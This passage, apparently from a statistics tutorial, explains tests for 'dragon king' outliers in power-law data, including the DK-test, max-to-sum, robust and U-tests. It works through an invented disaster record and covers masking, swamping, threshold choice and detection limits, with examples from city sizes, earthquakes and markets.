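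However, a high threshold can also create outliers. Pisarenko and Sornette found none among the 55 largest German cities, with α = 1.3. When they kept only the top 15 and fitted the line to the lower 11, α rose to 4.5 and all four of the largest cities qualified as dragon kings. When they cut the American agglomerations from 39 to 14, New York, Los Angeles and Chicago became outliers in one of their tests. They had chosen those 14 because they seemed to depart from the rest on the graph, so the apparent departure had influenced the choice of threshold. They suggest defining a dragon king relative to a stated number of preceding events. This discloses the comparison group, but it lets a large event qualify whenever some comparison group makes it look extreme.

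Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and concluded that there is usually no "correct threshold", because most distributions change gradually into their tails. They applied many of the procedures to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. The chosen thresholds ranged from about 13 millimetres, which was exceeded on more than 650 days, to 118 millimetres, which was exceeded on only one. Most of the resulting estimates of the hundred-year rainfall lay between 107 and 180 millimetres, but the lowest was 48 and the highest was 348.

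The plots are also hard to read. Neighbouring estimates share most of their data, so they tend to agree even when no power law holds, and the curve can wander like a random walk. Belzile and Davison advise plotting the estimates against the logarithm of the number of events above u. The popular method of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman chooses u automatically, by minimizing the largest gap between the observed and fitted shares of events above each size. According to Belzile and Davison, it tends to set the threshold too high.

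A sensible analyst therefore reports results for a range of thresholds. For samples of 10 to 100 events, Wheatley and Sornette propose a rough rule of accepting an outlier only if the test rejects the power law at about n/10 consecutive thresholds, where n is the number of events. With 50 events, that means five thresholds in a row, each dropping one more of the smallest events. With about ten events, as in the invented record, the rule requires only one rejection, so it doesn't protect against a result that depends on the choice of threshold.

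## Run the tests on the largest events

An analyst who has fixed the events, the measure of size and the threshold can calculate how often a pure power law would produce a suspect as extreme as the one observed. Some tests measure how extreme the suspect is by the gap between it and the next-largest event, others by its share of the total log excess, and others by its distance from a fitted line. All of them start from the log excesses, sorted from the largest, y₁, to the smallest, yₙ.

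In the invented record, the suspect's log excess is 6.00, the next largest is 1.93, and all ten add up to 13.07.

### The DK-test

Pisarenko and Sornette built the DK-test on the gaps between neighbouring log excesses. The k-th gap from the top is yₖ − yₖ₊₁, and the last gap is yₙ, the distance from the smallest event to the threshold.

Gaps near the top are wider on average, even when every event follows the same law. Suppose n light bulbs burn out independently, each at a constant rate α regardless of age. While k bulbs are still burning, failures come at rate kα, so the average wait for the next one is 1/(kα). The bulbs' lifetimes correspond to the log excesses, and the waits correspond to the gaps. The average gap is therefore 1/α between the largest and second-largest events, and half that between the second and third.

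Multiplying the k-th gap by k removes the difference:

zₖ = k × (yₖ − yₖ₊₁), with zₙ = n × yₙ

Under the null hypothesis, the z values are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1/α. In the invented record, z₁ is 6.00 − 1.93 = 4.07. The other nine z values are within 0.01 of 1, because the rest of the record closely follows a power law with α = 1.

For r suspects, the test statistic is the average of the first r values divided by the average of the rest:

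T = [(z₁ + … + zᵣ)/r] / [(zᵣ₊₁ + … + zₙ)/(n − r)]

α only sets the scale of the z values, so it cancels in the ratio T. An exponential variable is a constant times a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom. T is a ratio of two averages of such variables, so it has an F distribution with 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom, and any statistics program or spreadsheet can compute the p-value.

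With one suspect, no program is necessary. If the other n − 1 values add up to S, then z₁ exceeds T times their average with probability e^(−αTS/(n−1)). Averaging this over all possible values of S gives one factor of 1/(1 + T/(n−1)) for each of the n − 1 ordinary values, so

p = (1 + T/(n−1))^(−(n−1))

T is 4.07 and p is 1.452^(−9), or 0.035. If the analyst had known in advance that α was 1, the p-value would have been e^(−4.07), or 0.017. Estimating α from nine events roughly doubles the p-value.

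The formula needs averages in both places, but Wheatley and Sornette print sums, as do Li, Sornette and colleagues (2024) in *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*. Both papers still use the same F distribution. With sums, the ratio for the invented record is 0.45 instead of 4.07, which gives a p-value of 0.64, so the test misses the giant.

Pisarenko and Sornette advise using only the top 20 to 30 events, because multiplying by a large k magnifies small errors in the sizes of the smaller ones. They also plot the p-value against the number of gaps in the comparison. For London among British cities, the p-value stays above 0.10 when they compare the top gap with only the next two to four, and falls below 0.10 when they compare it with five or more. A p-value above 0.90 means that the top gaps are unusually narrow, as they would be if something limited the largest events. Pisarenko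 and Sornette call such events "negative Dragon-Kings".

### The largest event's share of the total

The z values add up to the same total as the log excesses, because the k-th gap is part of the log excesses of exactly k events. The DK-test for one suspect therefore depends only on the top gap's share of the total. In the record that share is 4.07/13.07, or 0.31, and (1 − 0.31)^9 gives the p-value of 0.035 again.

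The max-to-sum test uses the share of the largest event instead of the largest gap:

s = y₁ / (y₁ + … + yₙ)

Under a pure power law, the n shares behave like the pieces of a stick broken at n − 1 random points. The leftmost piece is longer than s only if all n − 1 breaks fall to the right of s, which has probability (1 − s)^(n−1). Every piece has the same chance, and any of the n could be the longest, so the first approximation is n(1 − s)^(n−1). This counts some sticks twice, namely those in which two pieces are both longer than s. Correcting for the overlap gives the exact p-value:

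p = n(1 − s)^(n−1) − [n(n−1)/2] × (1 − 2s)^(n−1) + …

The terms continue with alternating signs, and the series stops when the bracket would become negative. When s is above one half, only the first term remains.

In the invented record, s is 6.00/13.07, or 0.46, so p is 10 × 0.541^9, or 0.040. The second term is less than one in ten million.

Wheatley and Sornette note that this test has optimal properties when there is a single outlier and it comes from an exponential distribution with a larger mean, which for sizes means a power law with a smaller α. They also describe an older test, the Dixon test, which divides the largest log excess by a smaller one. For one suspected outlier, the ratio is y₁/y₂. In the record it is 3.11, and the p-value is also 0.040. Dixon's ratio ignores the other eight disasters, so it is usually the weaker test.

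### Several suspects at once

If the written mechanism predicts several outliers, the analyst can add up the r largest log excesses and divide by the sum of all the log excesses. This sum test can detect a group of outliers even when none of them stands out on its own. When r = 1, it is identical to the max-to-sum test.

The result depends on the choice of r. With r = 2, the invented record gives a p-value of 0.096 in the sum test and 0.081 in the DK-test. Both are below Pisarenko and Sornette's threshold of 0.10, so both tests would flag the disaster that killed 6,883 people as an outlier, although its size is exactly what the power law predicts. This error, in which a real outlier causes ordinary events to be flagged too, is called swamping. *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns* (2014) found that one huge outlier could make the DK-test flag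 10 to 20 ordinary events in a sample of 100.

Setting r too low causes trouble of another kind. The outliers left over stay in the total, where they inflate the denominator and make the suspects look less extreme, so that one outlier hides another. Wheatley and Sornette therefore proposed "robust" versions of both tests. The analyst names in advance the largest plausible number of outliers, m, and leaves the top m events out of the denominator. The robust max test uses

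R = y₁ / (yₘ₊₁ + … + yₙ)

and the robust sum test puts the top r log excesses in the numerator.

With m = 1, the robust max test gives the same p-value as the max-to-sum test, because R is then s/(1 − s), which increases with s. With m = 3, the denominator for the invented record contains only the seven smallest disasters, so R is 1.62 and the p-value rises to 0.074. Leaving out two ordinary disasters discards information about α, so m should be chosen based on the mechanism rather than as a precaution.

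The analyst can find the p-value of any of these ratios by simulation. Li and Sornette (2025), in *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as Potential Dragon-Kings*, simulate 10,000 data sets from the null hypothesis and calculate the ratio for each one. The p-value is the share of simulated ratios larger than the observed one. Each simulated data set should contain as many events as the real one, and the analyst must sort its events and leave out the top m, as with the real data. Because α cancels in the ratio, the simulation can use α = 1. With 10,000 data sets, chance error in a p-value near 0.07 is usually below half a percentage point.

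Sornette and Wei (2026), in *Multiple outlier detection in samples with exponential & Pareto tails*, derive exact distributions for the robust ratios. The gaps provide one way to reach an exact result. Every log excess is a sum of the gaps below it, so yⱼ = zⱼ/j + zⱼ₊₁/(j+1) + … + zₙ/n. Substituting this into the robust max test turns the condition R > c into

a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ > 0

where aₖ is 1/k for k up to m, and (1 − c(k − m))/k for larger k. The chance that such a weighted sum of independent exponential variables is positive is

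p = the sum, over every positive aⱼ, of the product over all k ≠ j of aⱼ/(aⱼ − aₖ)

as long as no two weights are equal. This formula gives the 0.074 above, and a spreadsheet can evaluate it.

There are two common ways to decide how many of the suspects are outliers. In an inward test, the analyst tests the largest event first, then the second largest, and stops at the first one that passes as ordinary. In an outward test, the analyst starts with the smallest suspect, setting the larger ones aside, and moves to larger ones until one fails. That suspect and all larger ones count as outliers. An outward test has up to r chances of a false alarm, so each step needs a stricter cutoff than 0.10.

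### The U-test

Pisarenko and Sornette's second test compares each event with a fitted line. The analyst estimates α with the suspects' sizes left out, as described above, and calculates the chance q that a single event is at least as large as the suspect. The largest of n events is below that size only if all n are, so

p = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The p-value for the second-largest event is the chance that at least two of the n events reach its size, the p-value for the third-largest is the chance that at least three do, and so on. *Extreme Value Analysis of Wave Heights* uses the same reasoning to decide whether the largest value in a record is an outlier.

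In the invented record, the estimate of α is 1.0, so q is e^(−6.00), or 0.0025, and p is 0.025. The second-largest disaster has a p-value of 0.44.

Unlike the DK-test, the U-test treats the estimate of α as if it were the true value. Pisarenko and Sornette acknowledge that this makes the result approximate, and that it improves with larger samples. When α is estimated from nine events, the standard error of the estimate is about a third of its value. If the true α were 0.7, the p-value would be 0.14, and if it were 1.3, the p-value would be 0.004. The analyst can correct for this uncertainty by finding how often pure power-law records give a U-test value as low as the one observed. In records of ten events, a value of 0.025 or lower occurs 3.6 percent of the time, so the corrected p-value is 0.036.

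The results for the single giant are:

| Test | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| DK-test, r = 1 | T = 4.07 | 0.035 |
| Max-to-sum | share of 0.46 | 0.040 |
| Dixon | ratio of 3.11 | 0.040 |
| Robust max, m = 3 | ratio of 1.62 | 0.074 |
| U-test as published | chance of 0.0025 per event | 0.025 |
| U-test, corrected for uncertain α | same | 0.036 |

Every test compares the same suspected outlier with the same nine disasters, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. All the p-values fall between 0.01 and 0.10, even though the suspected outlier killed almost 60 times as many people as the next deadliest disaster.

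On real data the DK-test and the U-test can disagree. Pisarenko and Sornette fitted α = 1.56 to 61 Russian cities and tested Moscow and St Petersburg as suspects. The DK-test flagged both because the curve for the other cities bends downward all the way to its end, so the gaps just below St Petersburg are narrow and make the top gaps look wide. The U-test flagged neither because the line fitted to all 61 cities is shallower than the curve near the top, and a city of Moscow's size is plausible when that line is extended. Pisarenko and Sornette suggest that a lognormal distribution, which bends in this way, might fit better. Disagreement between the two tests is therefore a reason to recheck the threshold and the power law itself.

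### A confidence interval around the fitted line

Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, proposed a graphical test. They fit the power law to the events between the top 10 percent and the top 1 percent, then extend the fitted line to cover the largest events. If the line gives a share P of events above some size, the observed share among N events should vary around P by chance, with a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)/N). The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations above and below the line. Points above the interval are candidate dragon kings, and points below it indicate a tail thinner than the power law's.

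They applied it to insured losses from American catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. The fitted α was 0.97, and the three largest losses, from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the World Trade Center, all fell within the 95 percent interval. An earlier study of the 1990s losses had fitted a Pareto distribution to the whole data set and found an α about twice as large, which made Andrew and Northridge look like outliers.

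The interval's accuracy depends on the fit and on having enough data. In simulations of 1,000 power-law events, the 95 percent interval excluded the fourth-largest event only about 2 percent of the time, but with 5,000 events it did so close to the intended 5 percent of the time. When the 5,000 events came from a stretched exponential instead, the interval excluded the fourth-largest event in 96.5 percent of samples because the power law was the wrong model, not because the samples contained dragon kings.

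The interval works worst for the single largest event, which is usually the one of interest. Its standard deviation comes from a bell-curve approximation that is accurate only when several events are expected, and near the top the line predicts less than one. In the invented record, the line predicts 0.025 disasters as deadly as the suspect, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The one observed disaster is more than six standard deviations above that prediction. A bell curve gives such a deviation a probability below one in a billion, while the exact calculation in the U-test gives 0.025.

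The same flaw produces false alarms. With a correctly fitted line, the largest event lies above the 95 percent interval whenever the line predicts fewer than 0.18 events of its size. In a large sample from a pure power law, that happens about 16 percent of the time.

*Signatures of criticality in turning avalanches of schooling fish* (2023) replaces the bell curve with the binomial distribution, which gives the exact chance of any number of events. It then calculates the p-value from the narrowest interval that contains the most overrepresented point in the tail. This removes the largest errors, but the p-value is still too small because the analyst picks the most extreme point after seeing them all. For a suspected outlier chosen in advance, the binomial calculation is the same as the U-test's.

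### Fitting a cluster as its own component

A mixture model describes the outliers as well as the ordinary events. Wheatley and Sornette give most log excesses the exponential density of a power law, and the rest a bell curve with centre μ and width σ:

f(y) = (1 − ω) × αe^(−αy) + ω × (bell curve at μ with width σ)

Here ω is the share of events in the cluster, so nω estimates the number of outliers.

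To fit the four parameters ω, α, μ and σ, a computer starts from a guess and calculates the probability that each event belongs to the cluster. It then re-estimates the parameters with the events weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The analyst can then classify each event by its final probability, without having to choose r.

The likelihood-ratio test then compares this fit with a pure power law. The likelihood of a model is the probability density it gives to the observed data, and the statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. The mixture always fits at least as well, since it includes the pure power law as the case ω = 0. The usual chi-squared tables do not apply, because μ and σ have no effect when ω = 0. A safer method is to fit both models to many simulated power-law data sets and count how often the statistic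 is at least as large as the observed one.

A mixture model is useless for testing a single suspected outlier, because the bell curve can be centred on that event and made ever narrower. In the invented record, the statistic is 8.0 if the curve's width σ is 0.1 and 12.6 if σ is 0.01, and it grows without limit as σ goes to zero. The result therefore depends on the smallest width the software allows. With several events in the cluster, the distances between them determine σ and the problem mostly goes away.

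The choice of test can matter a lot, as it did for nuclear accidents. Wheatley and Sornette ranked accidents by radiation released, on a scale that is already logarithmic, and the largest four formed a tight cluster. With 15 accidents in the sample, the p-value was 0.48 for the robust max test, 0.17 for the robust sum test, 0.13 for the DK-test and 0.01 for the mixture model. In the fitted mixture, each of the top four had a probability of at least 0.94 of belonging to the cluster, and the fifth had a probability near zero.

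### Running the tests in software

*dragonking* (Wadhwa, Kelley and colleagues, 2018) is a free package for the statistical language R, with functions for the DK-test, the sum and max-to-sum statistics, their robust versions and the Dixon ratio. Only the DK-test function, dk_test, returns a p-value, so getting one from the others takes a simulation like the one above. The source code, *R/stat_tests.R* (2019), uses averages and the F distribution, which avoids the misprint. The package does not include the U-test or the mixture model.

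The functions expect log excesses, but dk_test accepts raw sizes without raising an error. For the invented record, the correct p-value is 0.035. Entering the raw numbers of deaths gives about 5 in 100 billion. Taking logarithms without first dividing by u gives 0.63, because the distance from one death to 1,000 deaths is then counted as an enormous bottom gap. With earthquake magnitudes, the analyst skips the logarithm but still has to subtract the threshold magnitude. The formula printed by Li and Sornette omits this subtraction, so the unknown slope no longer cancels.

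### Choosing the test from the expected pattern

Wheatley and Sornette simulated thousands of samples with known outliers and counted how often each test rejected the pure power law at the 0.10 level. In one set of simulations, each sample had 30 events and α was 1.

In simulated samples with a single outlier whose log excess was near 7, the inward robust max test detected at least one outlier 72 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the best outward test and 8 percent for the mixture model. In other simulations with a single outlier, the DK-test and the Dixon test were less powerful than the max-to-sum test.

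When three outliers were spread out beyond the largest ordinary event, the robust sum test detected them in 90 percent of samples when given the correct number of outliers. The inward robust max test detected them in 88 percent without being given that number. The mixture model detected them in only 50 percent, because a bell curve describes scattered points poorly.

The order reversed when the three outliers formed a tight cluster with log excesses near 5. The mixture model detected the cluster in 96 percent of samples and the inward robust max test in 8 percent, which is no better than its rate of false alarms. A pure power law produces a log excess of at least 5 in about 18 percent of samples of 30 events, so one such event is not surprising. Three are, but a test that starts with the largest event alone stops before it reaches the second. An outward test detected the cluster in 72 percent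 of samples. The mixture model had an advantage because its bell curve matched the way the simulation generated the cluster, and real data may not fit that curve. It also raised false alarms in 16 percent of samples without outliers, more than the intended 10 percent.

The analyst should use the written mechanism to decide which pattern to expect, and so which test to run. If runaway events all stop at about the same size, as when an epidemic exhausts one population or a rupture breaks the whole sample, the outliers should form a cluster. If runaway events stop at very different sizes, the outliers should be spread out. An analyst who instead runs every test and reports the smallest p-value will find outliers in pure power laws much more often than the stated significance level.

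| Pattern at the top | Suitable test | Detection rate with 30 events | Tests to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One giant | Max-to-sum, or robust max applied inward | 72% (robust max) | Mixture model (8%) |
| Several, spread out | Robust max applied inward, or robust sum if the mechanism fixes the number | 88% and 90% | Mixture model (50%) |
| A tight cluster | Mixture model, with an outward test as a check | 96% and 72% | Robust max applied inward (8%) |

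## Guard against false alarms and hidden outliers

Tests for dragon kings compare a few suspected outliers with the rest of the data. They can produce a false alarm if the analyst tests too few or too many suspected outliers, if the ordinary events do not follow a power law, or if the analyst makes choices after looking at the data. Some of these problems can also hide a real outlier.

### One outlier can hide another

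If the second-deadliest disaster in the invented record had killed 330,300 people instead of 6,883, its log excess would be 5.80, just behind the deadliest disaster at 6.00, and both would lie far beyond the other eight. Yet the p-value of the DK-test for one suspect would rise from 0.035 to 0.90, because the test depends on the gap between the two largest events, which would shrink from 4.07 to 0.20. Statisticians call this error "masking" because one outlier hides another.

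The second giant event also weakens the max-to-sum test, though less. It adds 3.87 to the total log excess, so the largest event's share falls from 46 to 35 percent and the p-value rises from 0.040 to 0.19.

Testing both giants together solves the problem, since the DK-test for two suspects gives a p-value of 0.013. But an analyst who tests two suspects in the original record, which has only one giant, commits the opposite error of swamping and flags an ordinary disaster as well. The DK-test gives these p-values as the number of suspects increases:

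| Suspects tested together | Original record, one giant | Altered record, two giants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.093 |

When the data contain two true outliers, the p-value stays below 0.10 in tests of up to five suspected outliers. An analyst who expected five would therefore mislabel three ordinary disasters as dragon kings.

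The smallest p-value in each column falls at the correct number of outliers, but this is not a reliable way to count them. When Wheatley and Sornette simulated samples with known outliers, the rejection rate declined only slowly as they added ordinary events to the suspected outliers. They consider masking the more serious error because it can prevent any discovery, whereas swamping occurs in a record that does contain a real outlier. Swamping still matters when estimating risk from the remaining events.

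Masking may have affected a well-known negative result. In *Identifying multiple outliers in heavy-tailed distributions with an application to market crashes*, Schluter and Trede (2008) concluded that the stock market crash of 19 October 1987 was not structurally unusual. Wheatley and Sornette object that the second-largest fall in the data, from October 1989, was of similar size once adjusted for the volatility of the time, so a test based on the ratio of the two was very unlikely to flag the 1987 crash.

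### Inward and outward tests

Testing events one at a time, either inward from the largest or outward from the smallest suspected outlier, makes the result depend less on a guess about how many outliers there are.

An inward test with the ordinary max-to-sum statistic misses the outliers in the altered record, because the largest event has a p-value of 0.19 and the test stops there. The robust max test with m = 2 avoids this by leaving the top two events out of the denominator. It gives a p-value of 0.057 for the deadliest disaster in both records, because the size of the second-deadliest no longer affects the calculation. The analyst then removes the deadliest disaster and tests the next one against the remaining eight. Its p-value is 0.64 in the original record and 0.021 in the altered one, so the test correctly finds one outlier in the original record and two in the altered one.

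An outward test with two suspected outliers sets the deadliest disaster aside and tests the second-deadliest first. The p-value is again 0.64 in the original record and 0.021 in the altered one. In the altered record the test stops there and counts both disasters as outliers. In the original record it goes on to test the deadliest disaster, which has a p-value of 0.040.

In a two-step test, a stricter cutoff of 0.05 at each step keeps the overall false-alarm rate within 0.10, because the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step. Both giants meet this cutoff. An inward test needs no such adjustment, because it can raise a false alarm only if it flags the first event it tests.

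The stricter cutoff becomes costly when there are many suspects. For 50 events and up to ten suspects, Wheatley and Sornette found that each step of the outward max-to-sum test needs a cutoff of 0.018. In their simulations with 50 events and α = 1, the tests rejected the power law in these shares of samples:

| What the sample contains | Inward robust max | Outward max-to-sum | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
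| No outliers | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| One giant, log excess near 7 | 64% | 30% | 9% |
| Five outliers in a tight cluster near 5 | 4% | 91% | 95% |
| Five outliers, spread out | 95% | 96% | 63% |

As with 30 events, the inward test does best on a lone giant and worst on a tight cluster. It flags the cluster even less often than it raises a false alarm in samples without outliers. This happens because, with m = 10, the robust denominator leaves out the ten largest events. Those are all ordinary in a pure power-law sample, but usually only five of them are ordinary in a sample with five clustered outliers. The denominator therefore contains larger ordinary events than the test allows for, which makes the suspect look smaller by comparison.

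The outward test also flagged more events per false alarm than the inward test. In samples without outliers, a false alarm from the inward test typically flagged one event. A false alarm from the outward test typically flagged six, and a quarter of them flagged nine or more. Even when a sample contained one real, very large outlier, the outward test typically counted three.

*The Rényi Outlier Test* (2024) describes a test based on the same rescaled gaps as the DK-test, but it combines results for several numbers of suspects, up to a stated maximum, into one p-value that allows for the repeated attempts. According to the paper, choosing too few suspects reduces power somewhat, but choosing far too many would "crush the power". The method starts from a p-value for each event, so applying it to a power law requires knowing α or accounting for the error in estimating it.

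### When the ordinary events do not follow a power law

All these p-values assume that the ordinary events follow a power law. If their real tail is heavier, it will produce very large events that look like outliers. This mistake is rarely detectable in a small sample.

Wheatley and Sornette demonstrated this with simulated log excesses that had no outliers but followed a Weibull distribution, in which

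P(Y > y) = exp(−(y/τ)^κ)

This is the exponential distribution that a power law requires when κ is 1, and large values are more common when κ is below 1. Wheatley and Sornette drew samples of 30 events and tested the three largest as suspected outliers at the 0.10 level.

With κ near 0.6, a likelihood-ratio test that compared the exponential with the true distribution failed to reject the exponential about half the time. An analyst who kept the exponential in such cases would get false alarms 30 to 50 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, depending on the test. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a common check of whether data fit a distribution, detected the error even less often.

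The same distribution would make the giant in the invented record fairly ordinary. If the log excesses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the largest of ten reaches 6.00 in 2.5 percent of records. If they follow a Weibull distribution with the same mean and κ = 0.6, the largest reaches 6.00 in 21 percent. Analysts who doubt the power law can fit a heavier-tailed alternative of this kind without the suspected outliers, simulate records from it and recalculate the p-value. If the p-value changes as much as it does here, the finding depends mainly on the assumed law.

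Tests can miss real outliers when the ordinary tail is thinner than a power law. With κ between 1 and 1.5, which produces such a tail, the tests based on sums lost power, while the DK-test and the Dixon test gained some. Even with three real outliers in the sample, the direct comparison failed to reject the exponential 60 to 80 percent of the time.

Janczura and Weron fitted a power law to samples of 1,000 events from a stretched exponential, which has a thinner tail. The results depended heavily on which events they used for the fit. When they used the events between the top 10 percent and the top 1 percent, the fourth-largest event fell outside the 95 percent interval in 6 percent of samples. When they used those between the top 25 percent and the top 2.5 percent, it fell outside in 78 percent. For a hyperbolic distribution, whose tail is thinner still, the figures were 10 percent and almost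 100 percent.

Most of these errors are probably not false dragon kings, because the largest events of a thin-tailed distribution tend to fall below the interval rather than above it. False dragon kings appear when the analyst makes the reverse mistake of fitting a stretched exponential to power-law data. The fourth-largest event then fell outside the interval in 52 percent of samples with the narrower fitting range and 97 percent with the wider one. This error is a real concern because Laherrere and Sornette judged Paris against a stretched exponential when they proposed the original "king" effect. Janczura and Weron conclude from Nasdaq drawdowns that dragon kings are "a model dependent feature".

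When a test flags many events, this suggests that the assumed law is wrong. *Are There Dragon Kings in the Stock Market?* (2024) examines the volatility of the S&P 500 share index from 1970 to 2021, averaged over periods of one to 21 days. For daily volatility, the U-test found no dragon kings relative to a straight line fitted to the tail. For longer averages, it flagged many events partway along the tail, while the largest lay below the line. The fit left out some of the largest values, chosen by eye. When it instead left out every value above 90 percent of the maximum, the apparent dragon kings almost vanished.

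The volatility data also violate the assumption that events are independent. Daily volatility stays correlated for about a week, and averages over overlapping periods share most of their days. One market upheaval therefore produces a long series of high values, which a test counts as separate events.

### Choices made after seeing the data

Even when the power law is correct, an analyst can get a low p-value by trying several versions of a test. If the analyst runs the DK-test on a long record from a pure power law, once for each number of suspected outliers from one to five, and reports the smallest p-value, that value will be below 0.10 in about 22 percent of such records. With only one and two suspected outliers, the figure is about 15 percent. Trying several thresholds or several tests raises the false-alarm rate further.

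The choice of threshold can have a much larger effect. When Pisarenko and Sornette kept 55 German cities, the lowest U-test p-value among the ten largest was 0.43. When they kept only 15, the top four had p-values from 0.0006 to 0.003. Reporting only the 15-city version would make the evidence for outliers look overwhelming.

Wheatley and Sornette's rule of requiring about n/10 rejections in a row is meant to prevent false alarms from scanning many thresholds. Such a scan will often find one low p-value by chance, but a long run of them is much less likely. The giant in the invented record passes easily. With all ten disasters above 1,000 deaths, the DK-test gives a p-value of 0.035. If the analyst repeatedly drops the smallest disaster and raises the threshold to its size, the p-value stays below 0.10 until only three disasters remain, which makes seven rejections in a row when the rule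 requires one for a sample of ten.

The rule is unreliable when the analyst uses the wrong law. At a threshold of 100 deaths, where the record has too few small disasters, the p-value is 0.26, which is too high for a rejection. Conversely, if a thin tail bends downward, every threshold above the bend may give a rejection, producing a long run even without a separate mechanism. The analyst should therefore check that the power law fits the remaining events at each threshold in the run.

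The choice of data can also change the result. Li and Sornette tested whether the 1975 Haicheng earthquake in north-eastern China was too large for the local pattern of smaller earthquakes. They used three boundaries for the surrounding cluster and three time windows, covering events before the earthquake, after it, or both. They also tried two magnitudes for the earthquake, 7.4 on the local scale and 7.0 on the moment scale. The 18 p-values ranged from 0.006 to 0.155. With only earlier events, none was above 0.014. When later events were included, every p-value for magnitude 7.0 was above 0.10.

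Li and Sornette reasonably prefer the local scale because it matches the rest of the catalogue, and they publish all the results. But they also use the data to choose which events to test, by looking for the magnitude above which the largest events begin to depart from the fitted law. They do not describe repeating that search in the simulated data sets used to calculate the p-values. Without that step, the p-values would be too small, because the simulations would not account for the search.

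Riva, Neuman and Guadagnini (2013), in *On the identification of Dragon Kings among extreme-valued outliers*, generated 12 artificial signals, each from a single heavy-tailed distribution, so none contained a real dragon king. Janczura and Weron's interval, the U-test and the DK-test all still flagged some of the extreme values as dragon kings. Riva and colleagues conclude that the tests are not robust enough to identify dragon kings reliably.

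That verdict seems too harsh on the U-test and the DK-test. Each signal had two tails, one of large rises and one of large falls, giving 24 chances for a false alarm about the largest event. At the 0.10 level, a test working as designed would raise 2.4 false alarms on average. The U-test flagged the largest event in four tails, and a test working as designed would flag four or more about one time in five. The results are better evidence that a single positive among many data sets means little. The interval performed worse, as expected, because it is unreliable for the largest events.

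Multiplying the smallest p-value from tests of k data sets by k gives an upper limit on the chance of a result that extreme in any of them. This works only if k counts every data set tested, including unpublished ones.

### What the tests find in city sizes

Cities are a good example of these problems together, because the data are public and researchers have applied several tests to the same countries. Pisarenko and Sornette used the DK-test and the U-test. Wheatley and Sornette applied the robust sum test to up to 35 of the largest cities in each country and varied how many they included.

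| Suspect | DK-test | Lowest U-test p-value among the ten largest | Robust sum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, as a city | Below 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.001 to 0.05 |
| London, as an agglomeration | Above 0.10 | 0.52 | Not tested |
| Moscow and St Petersburg | Below 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| Paris, as a city | Above 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Paris, as an agglomeration | 0.007 | 0.145 | 0.02 to 0.15 |
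| Jakarta | Not tested | Not tested | Below 0.10 only among the top 6 to 10 cities |
| Berlin, among 55 German cities | Above 0.10 | 0.43 | Not tested |

London is the only suspected outlier that all three tests flag, and Wheatley and Sornette call it "absolutely clear" that it is one. But this holds only when cities are defined by their administrative boundaries. Whether London is a dragon king therefore depends on whether the supposed mechanism acts on a local authority or on a continuous built-up area. The built-up area seems the more natural choice for an argument about urban growth.

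When the boundaries change, the U-test p-value for Paris hardly moves, while the DK-test goes from detecting no outlier to giving a p-value of 0.007. The Paris agglomeration has about seven times the population of the next largest. Under the fitted power law, with α of 1.332, the probability of a gap at least that wide is 7^(−1.332), or about 7 percent. The DK-test can give 0.007 only if the gaps among the smaller agglomerations are much narrower than that law predicts. They would be if the French tail bends downward, as Pisarenko and Sornette report. Paris may still be exceptional, but the p-value of 0.007 partly reflects a poor fit of the power law to the other agglomerations.

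A similar bend makes the DK-test and the U-test disagree about Moscow and St Petersburg. The robust sum test does little to settle this, because its p-value averages 0.09 and moves above and below 0.10 as the number of cities changes.

Jakarta shows a weakness of the run rule. For a sample of 35 cities, the rule requires three or four consecutive rejections. Jakarta has five, which meets the requirement, but they come from samples of only six to ten cities. Wheatley and Sornette describe the evidence for cities like this as only moderate or suggestive.

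The DK-test also flagged the three largest Canadian agglomerations, but only when Pisarenko and Sornette compared them with exactly five gaps. It flagged the two largest in Brazil only with six, seven or eight gaps. The U-test flagged neither group. Pisarenko and Sornette are right not to count these results among their findings, because chance would produce such narrow ranges.

Testing many countries weakens the evidence further. Pisarenko and Sornette tested administrative cities in 13 countries. Excluding the 15-city version for Germany, the DK-test flagged Britain and Russia, and the U-test flagged only Britain. If all 13 countries followed pure power laws, a test at the 0.10 level would raise at least one false alarm 75 percent of the time and at least two 38 percent of the time. Varying the number of gaps in the comparison gives the DK-test more chances of a false alarm.

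The result for the Paris agglomeration remains significant, but only narrowly, after correcting for the six countries whose agglomeration results Pisarenko and Sornette list. Multiplying the Paris p-value of 0.007 by six gives 0.042. However, they say they ran the tests on many more countries. If the total was 15 or more, the corrected p-value would exceed 0.10.

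## Work out how large an event must be to be detected

A real dragon king can go undetected by every test, because a pure power law also leaves wide gaps between its largest events. An analyst can calculate how large an event must be for a test to flag it from only α and the number of events. It is best to do this before running the test, which may have almost no chance of detecting one.

### The gap that the DK-test requires

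For one suspect, the p-value of the DK-test is (1 + T/(n−1))^(−(n−1)), where T is the top gap in log excess divided by the average of the other rescaled gaps. Setting the p-value to 0.05 and solving for T gives

T = (n − 1) × (20^(1/(n−1)) − 1)

With 20 events, T is 3.245. The other rescaled gaps average about 1/α, so the top gap has to be about 3.245/α. A gap in log excess is the logarithm of the ratio between two sizes, so the largest event must be about e^(3.245/α) times as large as the second. The same calculation for other numbers of events gives these ratios:

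| Events above u | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.3 | 86 | 7,500 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 35 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 5.1 | 26 | 658 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 22 | 480 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 21 | 440 |
| Unlimited | 4.5 | 20 | 400 |

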